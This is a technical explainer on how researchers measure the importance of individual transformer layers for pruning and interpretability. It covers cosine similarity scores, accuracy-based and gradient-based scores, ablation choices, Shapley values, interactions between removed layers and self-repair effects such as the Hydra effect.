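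The construction relies on two conditions. First, the layer that matters makes a small change that later layers amplify (a "snowball effect"). Second, some dimensions of the hidden state have no influence on the answer, so other layers can make large changes in those dimensions and score higher than the layer that matters.

A simplified version of the proof uses only three layers and a hidden state of three numbers. The model answers A if the first number of the final state is larger than the second, and B otherwise, so the final value of the third number doesn't affect the answer.

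| Layer | What it adds | State after it | Cosine score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | (0, 1, 0) | |
| 1 | 100 to the third number | (0, 1, 100) | 0.99 |
| 2 | 1 to the first number | (1, 1, 100) | 0.00005 |
| 3 | 100 times the first number to itself, and −100 to the third | (101, 1, 0) | 0.99 |

The intact model outputs A. Without layer 2, the final state is (0, 1, 0) and the output is B. Layer 1 has a score of 0.99 but no effect on the output.

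The theorem shows that such a transformer can exist, but not that training produces one. Even so, it means that a low score doesn't guarantee in general that a layer is safe to remove. Both conditions are also plausible in trained models. Later layers respond nonlinearly to their inputs, and Elhage and colleagues found that the unembedding mostly uses a small fraction of the residual stream, so many changes to the stream could leave a given answer unaffected.

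### How well the score predicts the damage

To find out how often this happens, Hinostroza and colleagues removed single layers from Pythia, Mistral and OLMo and measured accuracy on ten datasets, including web text, code, mathematics and several multiple-choice tests. They left out the first two and last two layers of each model, which are obviously important, and compared the remaining 28 layers' cosine scores with the change in accuracy after removal.

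If the score worked perfectly, a higher score would always go with a larger fall in accuracy, and the correlation would be close to −1. The measured correlations were −0.46 in Pythia, −0.23 in Mistral and −0.15 in OLMo. Squaring them shows that a straight-line fit on the score accounts for 21, 5 and 2 percent of the variation in accuracy. Leaving out the four outer layers probably weakened the correlations, since their importance is easiest to detect. But the choice seems reasonable, because a pruning method mostly has to choose among the middle layers.

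Hinostroza and colleagues also ranked the 28 layers by cosine score and by actual damage. The two ranks differed in 93.8 percent of cases, hardly better than the 96.4 percent expected from a random ordering. An exact match is a strict requirement, though, because many layers do similar amounts of damage. The ranks differed substantially in 53.6 percent of cases, which is a more informative figure.

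The cosine score fails most clearly on layer 16 of OLMo. The layer scores low, but removing it lowers accuracy by 66 percent on average across the ten datasets, and to the level of guessing on one test of science questions. Hinostroza and colleagues infer that later layers in the trained model amplify the small change layer 16 makes. That is reasonable given the large effect, although they didn't trace how the amplification happens.

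They also used these measurements to re-examine *What Matters in Transformers* (2024), in which He and colleagues found that cosine scores look nearly the same on every dataset and concluded that a layer's importance hardly depends on the task. The damage from removing a layer varied much more between datasets than the cosine scores did. Removing OLMo's layer 14 reduced accuracy by 41 percent on mathematics and about 1 percent on code. Removing Mistral's layer 23 improved performance on mathematics by about 25 percent and worsened it on code by about 6 percent. A layer's importance therefore appears to depend on the task, even though its cosine score hardly does.

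Some of the extra variation could be noise, because accuracy on a limited set of questions is less precise than an average over thousands of hidden states. A check on Llama 3 8B suggests that noise isn't the main cause. Samples of about 500 or more examples gave largely the same pattern of important and unimportant layers as 3,000 examples did.

### Scoring a layer by the accuracy it protects

Hinostroza and colleagues propose to use the damage itself as the score. For a task on which guessing gives accuracy r, a layer's accuracy-based score is

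score = 1 − max(accuracy without the layer − r, 0) / (accuracy of the full model − r).

If removing a layer lowers accuracy from 0.65 to 0.45 on a four-choice test, where r is 0.25, the model's margin over guessing falls from 0.40 to 0.20, so the layer scores 0.5. A score of 0 means accuracy doesn't change, 1 means it drops to the level of guessing, and a negative score means it improves. The formula makes sense only if the full model does better than guessing.

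To prune a model, they remove the lowest-scoring layer, measure the remaining layers again, and repeat. Measuring again matters because each removal changes how important the other layers are. When they pruned a quarter of Mistral on mathematics data, removing layers one at a time left an accuracy of 0.44, compared with 0.22 when they removed the eight lowest-scoring layers at once. The cosine score changes much less during pruning. It compares only a layer's own input and output, so removing a layer can't change the scores of earlier layers.

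The accuracy-based score takes much longer to compute than the cosine score because it needs one pass over the calibration data for each layer, while the cosine score needs only one pass for all layers. Pruning a quarter of Llama 3 8B took 4.6 hours on average with the accuracy-based score and under 9 minutes with the cosine score. Hinostroza and colleagues estimate that pruning half of a 70-billion-parameter model with the accuracy-based score would take between 1.1 and 8.5 days on two high-end GPUs.

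Its advantage also depends on the calibration data. The table gives Llama 3 8B's average accuracy on eight benchmarks with a quarter of the model removed and no retraining. The intact model averaged 70.0.

| Calibration data | Cosine score | Accuracy-based score |
|---|---|---|
| Each benchmark's own training questions, with a separate pruned model for each | 59.5 | 67.5 |
| A tenth of the training questions from all eight, with one pruned model | 60.1 | 65.0 |
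| General web text, with one pruned model | 59.7 | 50.2 |

The accuracy-based score does very well when the calibration questions resemble the test. With questions from only one benchmark, the average ranged from 56.3 to 63.2, and no other benchmark was a good substitute for MMLU or for BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions. With web text, the accuracy-based score did 9.5 points worse than the cosine score. There, "accuracy" meant predicting the last token of each of 1,500 passages, a narrow measure of what a model can do. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* summarizes a study by Kim and colleagues (2026), which likewise found that the layers that look redundant in Llama and Qwen models change substantially with the calibration objective.

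Retraining narrows the gap between the methods. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, models retrained after losing a quarter of their layers averaged 60.5 with the accuracy-based score and 59.6 with the cosine score. Hinostroza and colleagues are generous in calling random removal competitive at this stage, because it reached only 34.6 percent on MMLU after retraining, compared with 61.6 percent for the accuracy-based score and 58.8 percent for the cosine score. The choice of method mattered more when models lost half their layers. After retraining, those models averaged 42.2 with the accuracy-based score, 31.2 with the cosine score and 20.5 with random removal.

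### A second look at reasoning and depth

If the cosine score picks the wrong layers to remove, a task could appear to need every layer when it needs only some of the removed ones. Hinostroza and colleagues tested this by repeating Gromov and colleagues' experiment on Llama 3 8B. When they chose layers by the original angular distance, MMLU accuracy again held up at first while GSM8K and HellaSwag accuracy declined. When they instead chose layers by accuracy on each task's training questions, HellaSwag accuracy stayed above 75 percent with 22 percent of the layers removed, and GSM8K accuracy changed little with two layers removed.

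The new method differs from the old one in procedure as well as score, because it removes layers one by one instead of as a block. When Hinostroza and colleagues applied the cosine score one layer at a time, the drop on HellaSwag also became less abrupt, so some of the improvement comes from the procedure. The result still refutes the strong claim that HellaSwag needs every layer. It matters less for mathematics, because two layers out of 32 are only a small part of the model.

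### What the cosine score is still good for

The cosine score is practical because it needs no labels or choice of task and takes a few minutes to compute. Hinostroza and colleagues compared seven methods, including one that ranks layers by perplexity after removal, and the cosine score had the best average when the calibration data was general web text. Its average stayed near 60 with every calibration set they used.

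This is compatible with its poor record at ranking. To prune a quarter of a model, a method only has to avoid the few layers whose loss would be disastrous, which doesn't require ranking all the layers correctly. The score seems to avoid those layers in Llama 3 8B. Using it to prune OLMo would be risky, because one of that model's most important layers has a low score, and the pruning comparisons didn't include OLMo. It is sensible to use the score to propose layers for removal and then test the pruned model, but the score is much weaker evidence of which layers a model needs to do a task.

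### Scores based on gradients

Gradient-based scores are a middle course between measuring change in the hidden state and removing every layer. They use the derivatives of the model's loss, its average negative log-probability for the correct tokens, to estimate what a removal would do. If f is the vector a layer adds and g is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden state after that layer, removing the layer changes the loss by approximately

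ΔLoss ≈ −g · f.

This calculation accounts for amplification by later layers. In the two-number example, each unit that the early layer adds to the second number raises the second token's final logit by 41. The layer adds 0.5, so the same calculation applied to the logit correctly predicts a fall of 20.5 when the layer is removed. The prediction is exact only because the later layer in the example is linear. In a real model, the estimate is reliable for small changes, but removing a whole layer may be a large change.

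In *GradMAP*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) use a simpler score, the average squared length of the loss gradient with respect to all of a layer's weights. One forward and one backward pass over the calibration data gives every layer's score. They remove the lowest-scoring layer, recompute the scores, and repeat. To justify this, they derive an upper limit on the squared change in loss, equal to the layer's score times a constant. They argue that the constant is the same for every layer, so ranking layers by score ranks them by worst-case damage. But the constant depends on the length of the layer's output and on how strongly that output responds to the weights, and both differ between layers. A layer with a lower score can therefore have a higher limit, so only the method's results can support it.

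Those results are good but modest. When Liu and colleagues used their score to remove a quarter of Llama 2 7B, the model's average accuracy on seven tests was 56.1, compared with 54.2 with ShortGPT and 66.8 for the intact model. Its perplexity was 21.5, compared with 33.3 with ShortGPT. In Baichuan2 7B, GSM8K accuracy was 11.5 percent, compared with 7.9 percent.

Liu and colleagues also report that their method took 123 seconds on Llama 2 7B, while ShortGPT took 831. The ShortGPT time is surprisingly long, because the cosine score needs only forward passes and scores all layers at once. It is even longer than the time they report for a method that tests each layer by removing it. Hinostroza and colleagues found the cosine score about 30 times faster than removal, so the claimed speed advantage over ShortGPT may reflect how Liu and colleagues ran ShortGPT.

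Using gradients doesn't guarantee a better choice of layers. When Liu and colleagues computed their score only once and removed all the chosen layers together, average accuracy fell to 50.1, below ShortGPT's. Hinostroza and colleagues tested another gradient score, which multiplies each weight by its gradient and adds up the absolute values. On Llama 3 8B, it averaged 52.4 with each benchmark's own training questions and 56.2 with web text, lower than the cosine score in both cases.

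## Measuring a layer by removing it

Cosine and gradient scores only estimate how much removing a layer would damage a model. Removing the layer measures the damage directly, but the result still depends on what the experimenter substitutes for the layer's output and how they score the damage.

### The procedure

A removal experiment usually goes like this:

1. Run the intact model on a sample of text and save its prediction at every position.
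2. Pick one layer and set its attention and feed-forward outputs to zero, so that h(l+1) = h(l).
3. Run the model on the same text again. Every later layer now computes its output from a different hidden state.
4. Compare the new predictions with the saved ones, or with the actual next tokens, and average over all positions.
5. Put the layer back and repeat with the next one, which makes 33 runs for a 32-layer model.

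### What to put in the layer's place

The obvious way to remove a whole layer is to set its output to zero, which is the same as deleting the layer. But *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be neutral. Suppose a layer adds (0, 10) to the hidden state on every text. Its output carries no information about the text, but the layers above were trained with that 10 present and may fail without it. If they do, zeroing the output would make the layer look essential, even though replacing the output with its average would change nothing.

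*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) compares several replacements, mostly for smaller components such as attention heads. The same options exist for a layer.

| Method | What the later layers receive in place of the output |
|---|---|
| Zero ablation | Nothing |
| Mean ablation | The average output over a set of reference texts |
| Resample ablation | The output from a run on another text, chosen at random |
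| Counterfactual ablation | The output from a run on a matched prompt with a key detail changed |
| Optimal ablation | A constant trained to keep the model's loss as low as possible |

According to *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024), mean and resample ablation delete the information in the output that varies across the reference texts and keep what is constant, so the result depends on which texts are chosen. If they are all questions about capital cities, the average output may still signal that the answer is a city, and a layer that supplies only this signal will look dispensable. Resampling can also insert specific wrong information, such as "Rome" in a question about France, so it can do damage that replacing the output with a constant would not.

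Zero ablation tends to disrupt a model more than mean ablation does. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) tried both while cutting a model down to the components needed for one task, and zero ablation required keeping more components to maintain performance. The paper's explanation is that zeroing even an irrelevant component can give later, relevant components inputs unlike those they normally receive.

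How much the choice between zeros and averages matters depends on the model. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) disabled the 1 percent of units most involved in grammatical tasks, once by setting their activations to zero and once by setting them to their averages. The performance drops from the two methods correlated at 0.988 to 0.999 in five models, including a Llama and a Mistral model, but at only 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2. In the five models, the average activations were already close to zero, so the two methods did nearly the same thing, but in GPT-2 they often were not. These averages are for individual units, and those for whole layers may be further from zero.

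Some evidence suggests that zeroing whole layers does avoidable damage. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PCC*, removed several layers from four Llama and Baichuan models, then fitted a scale and a shift to about 0.5 percent of the hidden state's dimensions, roughly 20 out of 4,096 in Llama 2 7B. This correction improved perplexity by 41 percent on average when the removed layers formed one continuous block, but by only 3.6 percent when they were scattered. Much of the damage from removing a block therefore seems to come from wrong values in a few dimensions, which a simple correction can fix.

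Zero ablation is still the right way to test whether a model can run without a layer, since pruning also removes the layer's output. Mean ablation is better for testing whether the model needs the layer to process the particular text. The two methods can give different results for the same layer, and both can be correct.

### How to score the damage

In an invented example, a model has to continue "She drank a cup of", and the actual next word is "tea". The table shows the effect of removing layer X or layer Y. For a single token, perplexity is one divided by the probability the model gave the actual word.

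| Model | "tea" | "coffee" | "water" | KL divergence from intact model | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0 | 2.00 |
| Without layer X | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 2.17 |
| Without layer Y | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 1.67 |

Top-1 agreement measures whether the top token stays the same after a layer is removed. By this measure, only layer X matters, but by KL divergence, layer Y matters over 200 times as much as layer X. Removing layer Y lowers perplexity on this text, but would have raised it from 2.2 to 20 if the next word had been "coffee".

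Averaging over many positions reduces the effect of chance, but the measures still weigh errors differently. Suppose removing a layer divides the probability of the actual next token by 22,000 at one position in a hundred and leaves all other predictions unchanged. Perplexity then rises by about 10 percent, while top-1 agreement falls by at most one percentage point. KL divergence from the intact model cannot show an improvement, so any evidence that a model does better without some layer must come from perplexity or accuracy.

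### Deleting and swapping layers in 16 models

In *Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad and colleagues (2025) deleted each layer in turn from 16 models. In a second experiment, they swapped two neighbouring layers instead. The models came from the GPT-2, Pythia, Phi, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5 families and had 124 million to 6.9 billion parameters. For each deletion or swap, they ran a million tokens of general text through the model.

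The altered models retained 72 to 95 percent of their original top-1 predictions without retraining, so even at the top of that range, about one prediction in twenty changed. The range can't include the first layer. On three benchmarks, interfering with the first or last layer was catastrophic, while most interventions in the middle did little harm.

Swapping two layers did less harm than deleting one. The running sum helps to explain this. If layers f and g follow each other, the state after them is

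h + f(h) + g(h + f(h)),

and after a swap it is

h + g(h) + f(h + g(h)).

If each layer gave the same output after a swap, the sum would stay the same, because the order of addition doesn't matter. Deleting a layer always removes a term from the sum. Lad and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between each sublayer's output before and after the swap in Pythia 1.4B and GPT-2 XL. The outputs mostly stayed similar, but those of the attention sublayers in the second half of Pythia depended more on their position. They use these results to propose that models work in four stages.

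Other researchers found the same general pattern but disagree about which layers are critical. When Belrose and colleagues deleted single layers, only the first was crucial, and every other deletion raised perplexity almost imperceptibly. They note that researchers had already found the first layer to be exceptionally important in image-recognition networks with skip connections. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* (2026) reports that removing either of the first two layers of Llama 2 7B is catastrophic. For 21 of the 31 layers it could test, removing the layer raised perplexity by less than 0.5 points, and the smallest increase was 0.22, for layer 12. Men and colleagues found that removing the last layer of the same model nearly doubled its perplexity. Part of the disagreement may be a matter of scale, because a rise of a few points is easy to overlook next to the damage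 from losing the first layer but is large for a model whose perplexity starts below 8.

### Shapley values

Removing one layer from a complete model can give a misleading measure of its importance if another layer does similar work. Suppose a two-layer model takes a four-option multiple-choice test. In the first case below, layers A and B largely duplicate each other. In the second, neither layer is useful without the other.

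| Layers present | Accuracy when A and B duplicate each other | Accuracy when A and B need each other |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Only A | 0.65 | 0.25 |
| Only B | 0.60 | 0.25 |
| Both | 0.70 | 0.70 |

When layers A and B duplicate each other, removing A lowers performance by 0.10 and removing B lowers it by 0.05, so both look unimportant, but removing both lowers it by 0.45. When the layers depend on each other, removing either one lowers performance by the full 0.45, so the two measurements add up to twice the maximum possible drop.

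The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised in the early 1950s to divide a group's gains fairly among its members, avoids this double counting. It averages a layer's contribution over every order in which one could add the layers. In the first case, A raises accuracy by 0.40 if it comes first and by 0.10 if it comes after B, so its Shapley value is 0.25. B's contributions are 0.35 and 0.05, so its value is 0.20. Together they make up the whole gain of 0.45 over guessing. In the second case, each layer gets 0.225. For n layers, the value of layer i is

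φ(i) = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! · [v(S with i) − v(S)],

where the sum covers every set S of other layers, |S| is the number of layers in S, and v is the model's accuracy with only the given layers present.

Zhang and colleagues computed Shapley values for Llama 3 8B, Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B on six tests of reading, science and common sense. They valued each attention or feed-forward sublayer separately. Llama 3 8B has 64 sublayers, so an exact calculation would require testing 2⁶⁴ combinations, or about 18 billion billion.

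They reduced this to about 250 with two restrictions. First, they never removed more than four sublayers at once, because a model that has lost many layers does no better than chance, and further removals change nothing. Second, they removed only adjacent sublayers, assuming that distant layers affect each other less.

These restrictions are reasonable, but they give up much of the advantage of Shapley values. If a layer has a backup ten layers away, the calculation never removes both, and the layer still looks unimportant. With at most four sublayers missing, the estimates can't differ much from the results of removing one at a time. Zhang and colleagues expect the restrictions to inflate the values without changing their order, though they acknowledge that the sampling may introduce bias.

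### Cornerstone sublayers

In all three models, a few early sublayers, which Zhang and colleagues call cornerstone layers, had much higher Shapley values than the rest. They then removed one sublayer at a time and averaged the loss of accuracy over the six tests. Their numbering starts at 0. In place of ordinary feed-forward sublayers, Mixtral has expert sublayers, each of which contains eight feed-forward networks and uses only some of them for each token.

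| Model | Cornerstone sublayers | Share of total value held by top three | Average drop, cornerstone removed | Average drop, other sublayer removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | Attention 0, feed-forward 0, feed-forward 1 | 29.1% | 29.3% | 1.6% |
| Llama 3 70B | Attention 0, feed-forward 0, feed-forward 3 | 37.0% | 36.7% | 0.9% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | Attention 0, experts 0, experts 1 | 37.5% | 23.5% | 1.3% |

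If all 64 sublayers of Llama 3 8B contributed equally, three of them would account for under 5 percent of the total. Removing a single cornerstone sublayer often reduced the Llama models' performance to the level of random guessing, while Mixtral stayed above that level on five of the six tests. Zhang and colleagues suggest that Mixtral depends less on any one sublayer because each token uses only some of its experts, but this is only a guess, since the study included just one mixture-of-experts model.

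They also observe that importance is more concentrated in the larger models. This comparison relies mainly on the two Llama models, because Mixtral differs in design as well as size. The 70-billion-parameter Llama also has 160 sublayers, compared with 64 in the smaller Llama, so each ordinary sublayer contributes less.

Zhang and colleagues propose that the early sublayers matter so much because they process the raw embeddings into a form that every later layer relies on. This fits the location of the damage, but these experiments don't test it directly. Removing these sublayers would do just as much damage if their main role were to bring the hidden state into its usual range of values. Mean ablation could help separate the two explanations.

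### A critical layer in the middle

SmolLM2-135M, a small model with 30 layers and 135 million parameters, is an exception to the rule that only the layers at the ends matter. Wietrzykowski (2026), in *Anatomical Heterogeneity in Transformer Language Models*, mapped all 30 layers and found that removing layer 11 did the most damage, raising perplexity by 63,419 percent, from 22.6 to over 14,000. Removing layer 17 lowered perplexity by 0.6 percent.

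In what Wietrzykowski calls ablation, he replaced each layer's weights with the average of the weights of the layers on either side, rather than removing the layer. The units inside a feed-forward sublayer have no fixed order, so unit 5 in one layer has no particular relation to unit 5 in another, and averaging their weights mixes unrelated functions. The altered layer then adds incorrect output to the residual stream, whereas a removed layer adds nothing. The huge number for layer 11 may therefore reflect the harm from a corrupted layer more than the model's need for the original.

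In a second test, he added random noise to a layer's weights instead of using its neighbours. The noise had half the standard deviation of the weights. The table gives the results for some of the layers.

| Layer | Change in perplexity with averaged weights | Perplexity with noise (22.6 when intact) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Listed as 0 | 38.6 |
| 1 | +2,737% | 54.7 |
| 8 | +2,396% | 58.4 |
| 10 | +9,871% | 58.7 |
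| 11 | +63,419% | 4,323 |
| 14 | +5% | 19.4 |
| 17 | −0.6% | 18.5 |
| 24 | +115% | 26.8 |
| 29 | Listed as 0 | 1,289 |

Layer 11 stands out in both tests, so averaging alone doesn't explain its sensitivity. But noise, like averaging, corrupts a layer instead of removing it. Layers 0 and 29 scored zero because each has only one neighbour, which left nothing to average, so their zeros don't measure importance. Wietrzykowski classes both layers as redundant, although noise in layer 29 raised perplexity to 1,289.

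This classification also undermines the only experiment in which he actually removed layers. Setting nine "redundant" layers to zero at once raised perplexity to 15.5 million. Layers 0 and 29 were among the nine, so the result doesn't show whether the model needed the other seven.

Wietrzykowski describes layers 14 and 17 as "anti-layers" that make the model worse, but the evidence is thin. He measured perplexity on ten sentences, so a change of 0.6 percent could easily be chance. The improvements with noise are larger, but noise in layer 5 also lowered perplexity slightly, even though averaged weights in that layer raised it by 8 percent.

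Better evidence supports the general idea that removing a layer can improve a model's performance on a given task. *TELL-TALE* (2025) reports that every model tested improved at mathematical reasoning after losing one to three layers, such as layer 3 of a Llama model. Choosing the best of about thirty possible removals will favour lucky results, so the true gains may be smaller. The paper also describes a separate experiment in which some layers lowered performance even in a transformer trained from scratch on a single simple task.

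Models other than SmolLM2 also have a critical middle layer. A cleaner example is OLMo's layer 16, which Hinostroza and colleagues removed outright. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026) found a milder version of the pattern by removing each layer in turn from six models and testing them on sentences with nested clauses. In four of the models, accuracy dipped clearly when the missing layer came from the range where the hidden states vary in the largest number of independent ways. Two other kinds of sentence showed no such dip, only strong effects at the first and last layers.

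Some models have critical middle layers, but their location and importance seem to vary across models and tasks. Layer 11 of SmolLM2 is likely one of these layers. The size of its effect is much less certain, and deleting the layer outright and testing the model on more text would be an easy way to check it.

### Removing several layers together

It would be convenient if one could measure each layer once and add up the results to predict the effect of removing several. In general this doesn't work. In the notation of *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* (2026), if Δ(S) is the increase in loss from removing the set of layers S, then usually

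Δ(S₁ ∪ S₂) ≠ Δ(S₁) + Δ(S₂),

because removing one layer changes the hidden states that reach the others. The single-removal score of layer 20 describes how much the model needs it when layers 0 to 19 are all present.

Removing two layers together can do less damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. Once removing one cornerstone sublayer has reduced a model to guessing, removing a second can't lower its accuracy much further. Among less critical layers, the combined damage is often greater than the sum.

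*Repair Changes Which Layers to Remove* (2026) divided each of four models into 14 to 20 groups of layers and compared the loss from removing groups together with the sum of the losses from removing each one alone. The paper defines the interaction share as the average gap between the two, divided by the average loss from joint removal.

| Model | Interaction share, 2 groups removed | Interaction share, more groups removed |
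|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 21% | 50% (6 groups) |
| Gemma | 15% | 31% (6 groups) |
| Llama | 7% | 25% (6 groups) |
| Qwen3-14B | 11% | 22% (4 groups) |

Adding the separate effects of removing each group is therefore a decent approximation for two groups in the Llama model and a poor one for six groups in the smaller Qwen model. This result is more convincing because the comparison uses loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. If removing either of two groups doubles perplexity and removing both quadruples it, perplexity rises by more than the sum of the two increases, but the increases in loss add up exactly. The interactions in the table are therefore additional to this multiplying effect.

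The paper breaks the gap down into terms for pairs, triples and larger sets. If c is the increase in loss, the term for a pair is

μ(i, j) = c(i and j removed) − c(i removed) − c(j removed).

A positive value means that removing both groups together does more damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone. In the earlier example with duplicate layers, the same calculation on accuracy gives 0.45 − 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.30. Among groups that could each be removed without more than doubling perplexity, the average term was positive for nearby groups and close to zero for groups more than about ten layers apart. This supports Zhang and colleagues' assumption that neighbours interact most. With three groups removed, the pairwise terms explained 52 to 76 percent of the gap. Interactions among larger sets of nearby groups grew as more groups were removed.

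Nearby layers may interact because they do overlapping work, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, so either can make up for the loss of the other. The second layer removed may also have been compensating for the loss of the first, an effect called self-repair. Even without overlap, the remaining layers may be able to handle one small change in their input but not two.

An experiment on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model suggests that removing layers hurts accuracy partly because later layers receive unfamiliar inputs. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) either skipped a block of consecutive layers or ran it twice. Accuracy collapsed in both cases if the block included layers from both before and after layer 6. Running a block twice removes nothing from the model, so the collapse can't be due to missing information. More likely, the later layers couldn't use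 the altered hidden states. Skipping blocks beyond layer 25 made little difference, and running layers 18 to 22 twice improved accuracy. These results come from one model and one set of exam questions.

Because layers interact, the best way to choose several layers for pruning is to measure again after each removal, as Hinostroza and colleagues do, or to test whole sets. Testing every set is practical only for small numbers of layers, since there are over 3 million ways to choose 7 layers from 32. Researchers therefore use search methods that try only promising sets. *Rethinking Layer Redundancy* argues that the calibration data may matter more than the search method.

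### Perplexity and cosine rankings choose different layers

Ranking layers by perplexity after removal gives different results from ranking them by cosine similarity. Wang and colleagues list the layers that two pruning methods removed from the same models. SLEB uses perplexity and LLM-Streamline uses cosine similarity.

| Model | Removed by perplexity | Removed by cosine similarity | In both sets |
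|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 10, 11, 14, 15, 23, 24, 27 | 23–29 | 3 |
| Llama 2 13B | 2, 12, 13, 14, 27, 29, 31, 33 | 26–35 | 4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9, 10, 11, 12, 23, 25, 26 | 23–29 | 3 |
| Baichuan2 7B | 4, 13, 14, 15, 16, 26, 27 | 23–29 | 2 |

Perplexity and the cosine score select few of the same layers. Two random selections would share one or two layers on average. Perplexity selects many layers from the first half of the model, where the cosine score selects none.

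However, the comparison exaggerates the difference between the two measures. LLM-Streamline trains a replacement for the layers it removes, and Wang and colleagues note that this kind of method works only for consecutive layers. Without that restriction, a cosine ranking could have produced a more scattered set of layers. The perplexity ranking can also change with the calibration text.

Which layers are best to remove depends on the purpose. *Structural Sensitivity in Compressed Transformers* compared the cosine score, which mostly selects deep layers for removal, with a score based on how much a layer amplifies or shrinks errors in its input, which mostly selects middle layers. Removing middle layers better preserved the model's ability to predict ordinary text, while removing deep layers better preserved its performance on specific tasks. The error-based score correlated only moderately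 with the damage from removing single layers of Llama 2 7B (rank correlation 0.46).

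## How later layers depend on and compensate for earlier ones

When a layer is removed, the change in output reflects both the loss of that layer's contribution and the response of later layers. Measuring these two effects separately helps explain why a layer can contribute a lot to an answer and still seem dispensable.

### Direct and total effect

A layer's direct effect is the amount its output adds to the answer's logit, with the final normalization's divisor fixed at its value from the intact run. Its total effect is how much the answer's logit falls when researchers remove the layer and let all later layers recompute their outputs.

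In an invented example, layer 20 adds 2.0 to the logit of "Paris", but removing it costs only 0.8. If we ignore normalization, the contributions might look like this:

| Source | Intact model | Without layer 20 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding and layers before 20 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Layer 20 | 2.0 | 0 | −2.0 |
| Layers after 20 | 5.0 | 6.2 | +1.2 |
| Logit of "Paris" | 8.0 | 7.2 | −0.8 |

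The direct effect is 2.0 and the total effect is 0.8. The later layers supply the missing 1.2, which is the amount of self-repair.

The total effect can also be the larger of the two, as when an early layer writes only information that later layers need.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, compared the two measures in Chinchilla 7B, a 32-layer model, using 1,209 factual prompts such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They measured both effects of every attention and feed-forward sublayer on the logit of the model's top token. They measured the total effect by resample ablation with 15 other prompts.

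They expected the total effect to be at least as large as the direct effect, since removing a sublayer takes away its own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. But for most prompts and layers, the direct effect was larger. The two measures also correlated poorly except in the late layers, probably because those have few layers above them that could respond. Early layers had large total effects and almost no direct effect.

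McGrath and colleagues measured each later sublayer's direct effect before and after the ablation to find where the difference came from. In one example, after they ablated the attention sublayer of layer 18, the attention sublayer of layer 20 added more to the answer's logit. The other attention sublayers hardly changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster in Greek myth that grew new heads when one was cut off.

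In the intact model, late feed-forward sublayers lowered the top token's logit. They lowered it less when an attention sublayer that had promoted the token was ablated. The attention response mattered more after ablations in early layers, while the feed-forward response accounted for almost all of the compensation by layer 23.

The compensation was incomplete even in the middle layers, where it was strongest and restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. It was most predictable at layer 23, where a linear fit explained 92 percent of the variance in the later sublayers' response.

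Earlier researchers had suspected that self-repair comes from dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them. But Chinchilla 7B self-repairs and was trained without dropout, so dropout can't be the only cause. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training may sometimes break components by accident and so reward robustness.

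### How complete and consistent self-repair is

Factual prompts are a narrow test, and a whole sublayer is a large thing to remove. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated single attention heads on ordinary text, including a million tokens for Pythia 1B. They defined

self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect.

For the "Paris" example, this gives −0.8 − (−2.0) = 1.2.

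Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, across several model families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. The compensation ranged from far less than the head's direct effect to so much more that ablating the head raised the correct token's logit. The average level of self-repair is therefore a poor guide to what will happen on a particular prompt. Rushing and Nanda concluded that a single clear explanation was unlikely and identified two mechanisms that each explain part of the self-repair.

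The first is the final normalization. A head's output often points in roughly the same direction as the rest of the residual stream, so ablating it makes the final hidden state shorter. The normalization then divides by a smaller number, which enlarges every other contribution. If S is the original divisor and S′ the new one, and no later layer responds, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · original logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect.

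Suppose the answer's logit is 10, the head's direct effect is 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. Removing the head changes the logit by 0.2 − 0.51 = −0.31, so normalization offsets 0.19 of the 0.5 loss. But this does little for the prediction, because normalization scales the other logits too. A rival token with a logit of 8 and no contribution from the head would rise to 8.16. The answer's lead over it would fall from 2 to 1.53, compared with 1.5 without any repair.

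The size of this effect depends on the type of ablation. Rushing and Nanda examined one head in Pythia 160M on the tokens where its direct effect was largest. The divisor shrank for 91 percent of these tokens under resample ablation, 99 percent under mean ablation and all of them under zero ablation. Setting a component's output to zero may therefore cause some of the robustness observed afterward.

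They estimate that normalization offsets around 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average. The estimate is rough because the raw percentages were often extreme, so they clipped each one to the range 0 to 100 before averaging.

The second mechanism is called anti-erasure. Suppose one component adds 1.0 to a logit and a later component responds by subtracting 0.7. Removing the first component also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by 0.3 rather than 1.0.

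A few neurons, the individual units inside a feed-forward sublayer, often account for much of this response. When Rushing and Nanda ablated a late head in Llama 7B, the most responsive of the 11,008 neurons in the final layer offset at least 10 percent of the head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases. The neurons that responded varied with the text. In a similar test on Pythia 160M, no neuron was among the ten most responsive for more than 16 percent of the tokens.

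### Backup or the end of opposition

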